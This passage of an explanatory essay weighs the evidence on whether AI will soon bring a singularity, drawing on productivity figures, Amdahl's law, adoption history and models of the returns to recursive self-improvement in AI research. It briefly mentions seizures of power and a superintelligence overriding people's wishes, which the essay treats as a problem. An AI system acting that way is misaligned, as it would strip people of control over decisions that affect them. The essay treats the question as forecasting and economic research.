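He concluded that a singularity was not near, which according to the post means not before 2100. A commenter there agreed that the tests are evidence against an early singularity, but said that one a hundred years away would still be among the most important facts about the future.

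The tests work well for a singularity that builds up over decades, because productivity and capital's share of income would start to change long before growth became explosive. They would give much less warning of a sudden one. Nordhaus's model assumes that machines will replace workers about as readily in the future as they did in the past. If an AI system suddenly became able to do jobs that no machine could do before, the earlier data would have given no sign of it.

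### What the figures for 2025 show

Nordhaus's data end before the boom in generative AI, so his test of productivity growth is worth repeating. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1909 Henry Adams predicted progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. But according to Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, American productivity grew by an estimated 1.9 percent in 2025, just below its long-run average of about 2 percent.

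Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, has a much higher estimate of 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the previous decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. But he relied on economic growth of 3.7 percent in the last quarter, and the official figure released in February 2026 was 1.4 percent, so the lower estimate of productivity is more believable. The Decoder also notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

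New ideas may explain little of even the 1.9 percent growth, because output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment or work their people and machines harder. Mint cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that puts underlying gains close to zero after removing the effect of heavy investment. Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* reports that an adjusted measure from the same bank rose by only 0.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025. In July 2026 the Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides still saw almost no sign of AI in the productivity figures, according to TechNews' *諾貝爾獎經濟學家潑冷水* (2026).

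The investment figures seem more consistent with an approaching singularity. Nordhaus's model predicts that information equipment will come to dominate the capital stock, and the economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related spending accounted for about 90 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. But Furman's estimate doesn't subtract imports, so it counts a chip made in Taiwan in full although the chip adds nothing to American output. Buying equipment also doesn't guarantee benefiting from it, as railway investors learned in the nineteenth century.

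Brynjolfsson explains weak productivity data with the "productivity J-curve". When a major technology arrives, firms spend years retraining staff and reorganizing their work. Statisticians count the cost but mostly don't count the new skills and procedures as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises. If a firm with 100 workers assigns five of them to redesign its business around AI, its measured output per worker drops by 5 percent, and the benefit appears only after they finish.

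It is quite plausible that productivity growth stays weak while an economy invests in a new technology and rises later, since steam and computers both took a long time to raise productivity. But if so, weak figures are consistent with both a coming boom and no boom. Brynjolfsson has made the theory testable by saying that the American economy is already leaving the investment phase. If productivity growth is no higher by about 2030, that claim will have been wrong.

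### Can statistics miss a boom?

Many economists suspect that the slowdown is partly a measurement error, because free services barely count toward measured economic output. In surveys by Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, the typical American wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, far more than anyone pays to use them.

But unmeasured benefits can explain a slowdown only if they have grown faster than before. The economist Chad Syverson estimated that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher, or over $9,000 per person, if productivity growth had not dropped after 2004. To explain that gap, the unmeasured benefits would all have to come from improvements since 2004, when people already had search engines and email. Syverson also found that the slowdown was no larger in countries that used digital technology heavily. Gordon notes that the old statistics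 missed enormous benefits too, since a family's first water pipe was worth far more than its water bill. Measurement error may make the slowdown look somewhat worse than it was, but it probably doesn't account for most of it.

### More researchers, and faster fields

A better reply is that ideas are getting harder to find, but researchers could become abundant. The estimates of Bloom and his colleagues come from a period when research effort grew by only about 4 percent a year, because researchers were human. If machines could do research, and research effort doubled every year, the same rule of thumb implies that technology would eventually improve by more than 20 percent a year. The historical slowdown therefore can't show that growth would stay slow if machines did research, though it does show how much extra research would be necessary.

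Averages also hide large differences between fields. Across the whole economy, each 1 percent improvement makes the next about 3 percent harder, but for chips the figure is only about 0.2 percent. A field that makes up 2 percent of the economy and grows by 30 percent a year adds only 0.6 percentage points to overall growth, and slower progress in housing or health care could easily mask that. An intelligence explosion would need fast progress in designing minds, but it could begin while crops, drugs and aircraft improved no faster than they do now.

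This reply is right to focus on AI, but AI is not obviously an exception to the pattern. AI test scores have risen steadily while companies have spent far more each year on researchers and computing. The study found the same combination of steady gains and rapidly growing effort in chips.

### Which figures would decide it

Gordon and Brynjolfsson have bet $400 on whether American productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029, with Brynjolfsson betting that it will. The terms are clear, but a result of 1.7 or 1.9 percent would be weak evidence of whether invention is slowing.

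A more demanding test is whether productivity growth stays above 2.5 percent for ten years. That would outlast the computer boom of 1996 to 2004 and be very hard to reconcile with Gordon's claim that the great inventions are over. The rise would also have to appear after adjusting for investment to count as evidence of better ideas. If growth is still below 1.5 percent in the mid-2030s, after firms have had a decade to reorganize around AI, Gordon will have been largely right.

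Even if Gordon is wrong, a singularity may be no nearer. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect an explosion in what AI can do, yet they think 4 to 5 percent is a reasonable forecast for annual economic growth over the next 10 to 15 years. Growth at that rate would end the great stagnation, but it would still be ordinary exponential growth.

Research productivity within AI would be the most informative measure for assessing the prospect of a singularity. If AI systems kept improving at the same rate after companies stopped increasing their spending on people, chips and electricity, better systems would be making up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If progress slowed whenever spending growth did, AI would be following the same pattern as computer chips and corn yields, where continued progress has required more and more research.

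## The case that superhuman minds would change the world slowly

Suppose that AI research does speed up, and that a superintelligence exists by 2040. Most people care about this because they expect it to lead to things like cures for every disease or factories without workers. Some sceptics think these things would still arrive slowly, because most of the time it takes to change the world isn't spent thinking. They can hold this view and still accept nearly everything that believers claim about clever machines.

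### Experiments take time

Kevin Kelly, who later called superhuman AI a myth, made this objection in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium. He granted that a smarter-than-human AI might well appear by 2045 but argued that "not much" would happen the next day. He was replying to a scenario in which the new AI solves protein folding within hours, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and two days later has a device that can build advanced nanotechnology.

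"Thinkism" is Kelly's name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run more experiments, and those can't go faster than the cells grow. Physicists who were a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation can run faster than the process it models, but researchers still have to check its results against that process. These limits apply to any route to superintelligence, since a genetically enhanced biologist would have to wait for cells to grow just as an AI would.

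For example, Moderna's Covid vaccine took far longer to test than to design. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so even an instant design would have saved only two days. American regulators authorized the vaccine 11 months later, after trials in which volunteers had to receive two doses four weeks apart and researchers then had to wait until enough of them had caught the virus.

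Protein folding supports Kelly less clearly. In 2020 the program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, so computation replaced much slow work. But the program was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over five decades.

Kelly's argument is very strong against the two-day scenario but much weaker against a transformation that takes ten or twenty years, and he hoped that AI would speed up discovery significantly. A cleverer scientist can also choose better experiments. Suppose a problem now takes 20 rounds of experiments, each lasting six months because cells take time to grow. If better choices reduce that to five rounds of the same length, the work takes two and a half years instead of ten.

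### From a new method to a changed society

Experiments are only part of the delay. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into four stages:

1. *Invention.* Researchers develop a new method, such as the large language model.
2. *Innovation.* Companies turn the method into products, such as a code editor that lets programmers check what the AI has written.
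3. *Adoption.* People and firms decide to use a product and learn how.
4. *Diffusion.* Use spreads through society, and organizations, laws and habits change to suit the technology.

Each stage has its own speed limits, and faster invention doesn't remove the limits on the other three.

People who expect slow change rely mainly on the historical example of the electric factory. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft that drove all the machines through belts. Owners at first just replaced the engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor to follow the flow of work and retrained their staff. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories got most of the benefit only in the 1920s. Steam took even longer. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian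 Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised British productivity only after 1830, six decades after James Watt patented his engine.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new tools slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

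Some of these limits are deliberate. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an AI system, however capable, can't fully replace a medical researcher unless society allows it to run large experiments on people, and they expect society to refuse.

Radiology seems to support their view. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Ethan Zuckerman reports in Prospect that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. This is good evidence that adopting AI doesn't quickly make experts redundant, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because those models do only narrow parts of a radiologist's job, such as spotting a tumour.

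Critics object to the comparison with electricity. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, because a superintelligence, unlike a dynamo, could plan a factory's new layout, write the training manual and answer workers' questions. It could therefore shorten the third and fourth stages as well as the first two, though it would have more trouble speeding up a planning dispute or a union vote.

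The second stage has already moved quickly for AI. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) described AI as immature, giving the example that developers were still adapting it to use tools such as a web browser. Within two years, AI agents were using such tools routinely. Early steam engines, by contrast, took decades to become efficient enough for most of their later uses.

Kapoor and Narayanan have updated their view without abandoning it. In May 2026 they and several colleagues examined Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $917. They found that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. Accepting this does little to weaken their argument, because they expect slow effects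 even if AI's abilities grow fast.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), extends this to machines that improve themselves. It argues that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. *Lab vs. Life* explains their view that AI advances through a back-and-forth between research and real-world use, so progress in the laboratory would also have to wait for customers to adopt AI. The guide acknowledges in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

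### Why the slow tasks come to dominate

Suppose that 90 percent of a project's time is thinking and 10 percent is waiting for an experiment. If the thinking becomes instant, the project takes a tenth as long. It is then ten times faster, and no further gain in intelligence can make it faster still, as long as it needs the same experiment. In general, if waiting takes up a share *w* of the time and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then

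speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. The table shows how fast the whole project becomes.

| Thinking becomes faster by a factor of | Half the time is waiting | 10% is waiting | 1% is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 |
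| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| Infinity | 2 | 10 | 100 |

A mind a thousand times faster than a human one is barely more useful than one ten times faster if half the time on a task is spent waiting, but ten times more useful if only 1 percent is.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, output comes from combining many tasks that can't easily replace one another, just as extra bricks don't make up for a missing roof. Growth then depends less on the tasks that improve quickly than on the essential ones that don't. Farming, for example, employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 percent now. As farms became more productive, most spending moved elsewhere, so doubling farm productivity again would add little to the economy.

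The result depends on the elasticity of substitution (how readily firms switch to cheaper inputs). An elasticity of one-half gives the same numbers as the table. Suppose the fast tasks start as 90 percent of the economy and become a thousand times more productive. With an elasticity of one-half, output rises to 9.9 times its starting level. With an elasticity of 1.25, the figure Nordhaus used for computers and workers, it rises to nearly 680 times, because cheap thinking can replace almost everything else.

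A good simulation can replace some experiments and a video call can replace a flight, but many essentials, such as housing, have no digital substitute. An elasticity below 1 therefore seems more likely for the economy as a whole, though perhaps not for every industry. Aghion and his colleagues also show that the ceiling can disappear if machines learn to do every task, including the physical ones.

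### How widely people use AI

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely because surveys define it differently. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in any part of their business in the past two weeks. A bakery that once asked a chatbot to write an advertisement counts as much as a bank that has automated a whole department, so the answers are a better measure of how fast AI is spreading than of how deeply firms use it. If, hypothetically, the share of firms using AI rose from 20 to 25 percent in a year, and adoption followed an S-curve at that pace, it would take nearly four more years to reach half of all firms and more than 11 to reach 90 percent. That would be much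 faster than electrification, but far too slow for a transformation within months.

Estimates of AI use in medicine depend heavily on what counts as using AI. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used it, but the guide points out that this includes software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12 percent said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11 percent the year before. Both figures predate the AI agents of 2026, so they may understate present use.

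Slow tasks could limit the gains from AI even in software, where nobody has to wait for cells to grow. Suppose that coding takes 40 percent of the time needed for a release, and the rest goes into deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If AI makes coding three times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that releases become only about 36 percent more frequent. Even if coding were instant, they would become only about 67 percent more frequent.

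These tasks may not stay slow, however. People still do most of the testing and approving, but AI may take over much of that work too. A change to a product can also remove an obstacle suddenly. According to the guide, under 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using its slower "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. Use rose dramatically once OpenAI added a feature that chose the model automatically.

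### A century of progress in a decade

The strongest opposing forecast comes from the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, who argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Forethought, which published the paper, says this looks likely even on conservative assumptions and may well begin before 2030.

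*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by a few percent. Suppose AI currently does the equivalent of 1 percent of human research. At twentyfold growth, it would do 20 percent after one year, four times as much as all human researchers after two, and 80 times as much after three. The paper's announcement adds that the forecast doesn't require AI to improve itself. It should hold even if developers soon stop adding computing power and find better algorithms more slowly, provided that AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers.

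Even if ideas keep getting harder to find, that alone would not make it impossible to fit a century of progress into a decade. American research effort has grown by about 4.3 percent a year, and a century of growth at that rate would multiply it by 67. To make the same progress in a decade, the world would need ten times as much effort at every stage, so effort would have to jump tenfold at the start and reach about 670 times its present level by the end. If AI already contributed as much as human researchers and its contribution kept growing twentyfold a year, it would reach that level in a little over two years.

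The weak point is the word "effort", because the historical figures include laboratories, equipment and technicians as well as thinkers. Adding twenty times as many artificial chemists would not provide twenty times as much laboratory equipment, so a large increase in thinking might be a much smaller increase in effort.

The forecast can therefore come true only if little of the waiting is unavoidable. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, and by Amdahl's law even infinitely fast thinking can't achieve that if more than 10 percent of the original time is spent waiting. Kelly suspected that thinking is only a small part of science. If he is right, instant thinking wouldn't even double the pace unless it also reduced the number of experiments needed.

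Progress could also be very uneven. Mathematicians need no laboratories, so a century of mathematics might well fit into a few years, but a study of whether a drug prevents dementia has to follow people as they grow old. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only until everybody has one, from inventions like the microscope, whose effects lasted longer because it helped scientists make further discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse are in effect predicting that AI will be a very powerful invention of the second kind.

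### Robots that build robots

Machines might overcome any shortage of laboratories and factories by building more. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an "industrial explosion". Factories currently need human workers, whose number grows slowly. If robots could do all the physical work, they could build factories that produce more robots, which would build more factories.

How fast industry grows depends on how long a set of robots and factories takes to produce a copy of itself, including the mines and power stations it needs. Industry grows about a thousandfold in a decade if copying takes one year, but less than sixfold if it takes four.

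Industry has occasionally grown at the faster rate. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so production doubled every year. But it did this partly by converting car factories and moving workers from other jobs. An industrial explosion would have to expand everything at once, including the slowest parts. A new chip factory takes several years to build, and a new mine often takes over a decade to open. Much of the delay with mines comes from exploration and permits rather than digging, so a determined government could shorten it.

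No general-purpose robot could run a factory in 2026, let alone build one, so this loop is a much more distant prospect than AI that does research on computers. A superintelligence might be very good at designing the robots, though.

### Dangers that don't need customers

Slow adoption delays benefits more reliably than it delays harm. A new medicine helps few people until regulators approve it and doctors learn to prescribe it, but someone making a biological weapon doesn't need approval. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons of mass destruction and seizures of power among the challenges that rapid progress would bring.

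Kapoor and Narayanan accept the point about attackers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026, they explain that their case for slow effects on jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, while their case about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They recommend making society more resilient, for example by helping software companies use AI to find and fix weaknesses before criminals find them.

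This is sensible, but defences work only if people adopt them. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it. If AI greatly speeds up both attackers and defenders, the defenders will still have to persuade thousands of organizations to act. The world could therefore still be dangerous even if AI raises economic growth by only a percentage point.

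### How much of the work really has to wait?

The two sides disagree mostly about what share of important work must wait on physical or social processes. Nobody has measured this share for the whole economy, and measuring it would be hard because people often can't tell which delays are necessary until somebody tries to do without them.

Past development times can be a misleading guide to how quickly a vaccine can be made. Before 2020, the fastest development of a new vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. The Covid vaccines took less than one, partly because governments paid companies to manufacture doses before the trials had finished, and regulators reviewed data as they came in. So most of those four years were avoidable. But the last few months would have been hard to eliminate without deliberately infecting volunteers, because researchers had to wait for them to encounter the virus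 in ordinary life.

Physical delays are therefore a stronger objection to a singularity than social ones. A rich company or a frightened government can often waive a rule or hire more inspectors, but neither can make a mouse age faster. Social delays may still last a long time, because many protect somebody. Patients want drugs to be tested, people want a say over power stations built near them, and a superintelligence that overrode those wishes would itself be a problem.

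Drug development would be a good test of who is right. New drugs usually take about ten years to go from the start of human research to approval. If AI-designed drugs still take that long in the mid-2030s, Kelly's objection will have held up well, even if the drugs are much better. If ordinary drugs reach patients in two or three years, without an emergency and without more of them proving unsafe, most of the waiting was avoidable, and a century of medicine in a decade would look much more plausible. We should learn sooner from software. If AI greatly increases the amount of code and the number of programs people use rises just as fast, deciding, testing and approving can't have been serious obstacles.

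## Whether self-improvement would run away or fade out

Suppose machines take over AI research and waiting for the outside world doesn't slow them down much. Better machines do more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But they find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. A singularity requires the first effect to outweigh the second until machines are far beyond the human level.

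### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad expects self-improvement to fade out. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that the growth needed for a singularity would follow. He thinks the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", though he admits that others may disagree.

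Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. The singularity hypothesis is that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, and most things that grow quickly, such as the world's population, slow down long before that. So he starts by assigning the hypothesis a low probability and asks for very strong evidence. This is reasonable, but how low the probability should be depends on how much growth superintelligence requires. Thorstad has in mind machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. A machine that far exceeded the best scientists in nearly all their work would already be a superintelligence, and reaching that level might take much less growth.

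His next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the remaining ones are harder to catch. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem and doesn't depend on who is working on it. He is right about that, but his comparison assumes a fixed number of researchers. If each discovery led to more researchers, the total rate of discovery could keep rising even though each researcher discovered less.

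The third reason is bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that can't speed up limit how much the whole process can. Thorstad adds that computer scientists have worked on some algorithms for so long that the best possible versions may be in sight. The evidence is mixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a study of all kinds of algorithms, which found that on large problems close to half of the algorithm families had hardly improved in decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every year or faster. Language models have so far been among the fast improvers. The computing power needed to train one to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

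Thorstad also claims that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion, which seems too strong. A bottleneck limits how fast a process can go, but it stops the process only if nobody can widen the bottleneck, and in AI research fewer and fewer jobs require people.

He then argues that any way of improving AI will eventually run into physical and economic limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if engineers push more power through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He is right that there are limits, but this doesn't show that they would stop AI short of superintelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thought on a tiny fraction of the power a data centre uses. Most people who expect a fast intelligence explosion expect it to come from better software on existing chips.

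The last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. If so, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing power.

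In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a good answer to the chess evidence. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead has about ten-to-one odds of winning, and a player with an 800-point lead has about hundred-to-one odds. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, and neither scale is obviously the right one. This removes some of Thorstad's evidence, but it is not evidence that self-improvement would run away.

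Self-improvement can also work through gains in efficiency, which are much easier to measure than gains in intelligence. If programmers halve the computing power that an artificial researcher needs, a company can run twice as many of these researchers on the same chips, and they can then look for further efficiency gains.

### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also argues that the two leading philosophical defences of the singularity don't meet the burden of proof. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. A sceptic can accept that the thesis was true then but deny that it stays true through many rounds of self-improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since some of Turing's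 contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers.

Bostrom's defence in *Superintelligence* starts from a formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Thorstad finds most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible but too weak. For example, an AI could read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library, and it has helped people only to a limited extent.

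Bostrom's most important argument for runaway growth relies on Moore's law. He supposes that computer systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. A system twice as capable would then gain twice as much from the same effort, so recalcitrance, the effort needed per unit of improvement, would halve whenever capacity doubled. Once the system supplied its own effort in proportion to its capacity, growth would become hyperbolic. Thorstad replies that the effort was never constant, because by 2014 it took 18 times as much research to keep transistor counts doubling as it had in 1971.

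This is a fair correction, but the same figures also pose a problem for Thorstad. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the result. That ratio would have been far more than enough for a runaway if better chips had automatically produced more chip researchers. They didn't, and chip research also needs factories and equipment that thinking can't replace. Still, the figures show that a field can have steeply diminishing returns and pass the test for an explosion, depending on how much harder ideas get to find.

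### The condition for a runaway

Whether self-improvement would run away or fade out depends on the returns to research, which researchers call *r*. This is the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For chips, *r* was about 5.

Suppose that each doubling of performance also doubles the research workforce, as it would if performance meant the number of artificial researchers that a company could run on its chips. To double performance again, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and so does the amount of research that each successive doubling takes. Twice as many researchers are now doing it. Each doubling therefore takes

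2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the last, and twice as many researchers take about 35 percent longer to do it. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If *r* is 2, each doubling needs only 1.4 times as much research and takes about 71 percent as long. Starting from a first doubling of one year, the times are then

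1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 + ... = 3.4 years,

by which date performance would, on paper, be infinite.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 4 times as long | 350,000 years | never |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 years | never |
| 1 | the same time | 10 years | never |
| 1.07 | 4% less | 8.2 years | 23 years |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
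| 2 | 29% less | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 5 | 43% less | 2.3 years | 2.3 years |

The top row uses Bloom and his colleagues' estimate for the whole American economy. If AI research followed the same pattern, self-improvement would fade out almost immediately.

Near the threshold, someone living through the first few doublings could hardly tell whether self-improvement was running away or fading out. Even a thousandfold gain takes about 14 years with *r* at 0.9, compared with about eight years with *r* at 1.1. The length of the first doubling also matters a great deal. If millions of artificial researchers appeared at once, it might take a month instead of a year, and every figure in the table would shrink by the same factor.

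### How large is r for AI?

When research effort and performance both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of performance divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every 15 months. For language models they settled on a doubling time of about six months, midway between a cautious estimate of eight months, which leaves out improvements made after the main training, and a generous estimate of about four months, which includes some savings from cheaper hardware. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, so *r* is probably above 1.

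*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their range as 1 to 4 and lists other published estimates beside it. The central figures are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

The answer depends heavily on how efficiency is measured. The number of staff at the leading AI companies has doubled about every ten months. If efficiency doubles every six months, *r* is about 1.6. If it doubles every eight months, *r* is 1.2. If it doubles every 15 months, as was found for image recognition, *r* is about 0.65 and self-improvement would fade out. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced the figure for language models, accept that an explosion is hard to rule out but say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that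 the data on both inputs and results are very imperfect.

Agreement among these estimates is also less reassuring because AI companies were buying far more computing power while their software improved, and researchers used much of it for experiments. An estimate that counts only people credits them with gains that came from the added computing power. If half of the gains came from that source, a return of 1.6 would fall to about 0.8 once the supply of chips stopped growing.

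Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden nevertheless think a large acceleration is more likely than not. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, they give figures they call guesses, with about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

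### Does scarce computing power block the loop?

A million artificial researchers with no chips to test their ideas on might achieve very little. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which measures how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it is above 1, researchers can make do with fewer experiments, and a software explosion is possible as long as *r* is high enough. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps useful research however many researchers there are. An explosion could then happen only if new ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

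Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, one per company per year. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies responded by using much more computing per employee, that suggests the two can replace each other. With this approach, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes runaway self-improvement more plausible.

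Then they changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need a certain number of experiments on models nearly as large as the company's best one, which get more expensive as the best model grows. The estimate dropped to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data aren't good enough to show which result is right. Nobody publishes how much computing power companies use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of computing. Another method lowered it from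 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. This works if researchers can test ideas on models of a fixed ability, but not if they must use the largest model their chips can train, because a full-sized experiment then always takes the same share of the chips, however good the software is. The argument therefore depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one large run.

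### Better at more jobs, or cheaper at the same ones

Counting artificial researchers as if they were interchangeable has an odd consequence. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If quantity can always make up for quality, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model that keeps two kinds of progress apart:

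- *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is the amount of work that AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires gains in both AI's efficiency and its capability. If efficiency improves rapidly but AI can do only 80 percent of the tasks in research, people still have to do the other 20 percent, and their pace soon limits the pace of research. If capability grows rapidly but efficiency stays the same, AI can do nearly every task, but the same chips are spread over more tasks and supply no more labour in total. Research then slows as ideas get harder to find.

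Each kind of progress has its own *r*, and both have to exceed 1. Tadepalli gets 1.07 for efficiency by dividing its yearly growth on a logarithmic scale, 0.92 (about 2.5-fold), by the growth in research staff, 0.86 (about 2.4-fold).

The estimate for capability starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After allowing for how much the remaining human tasks slow down the rest, he arrives at a capability return of 3.45.

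| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations in which Tadepalli drew each input at random from a range that covers the published evidence. The capability return is less secure than the main estimate suggests, since its median across the simulations is only 2.01. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. He stresses that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because different ranges would give a different share. The 49 percent suggests that the available data don't settle the matter.

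His more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. It is also the input researchers know least about, with estimates that differ tenfold. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth explode, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

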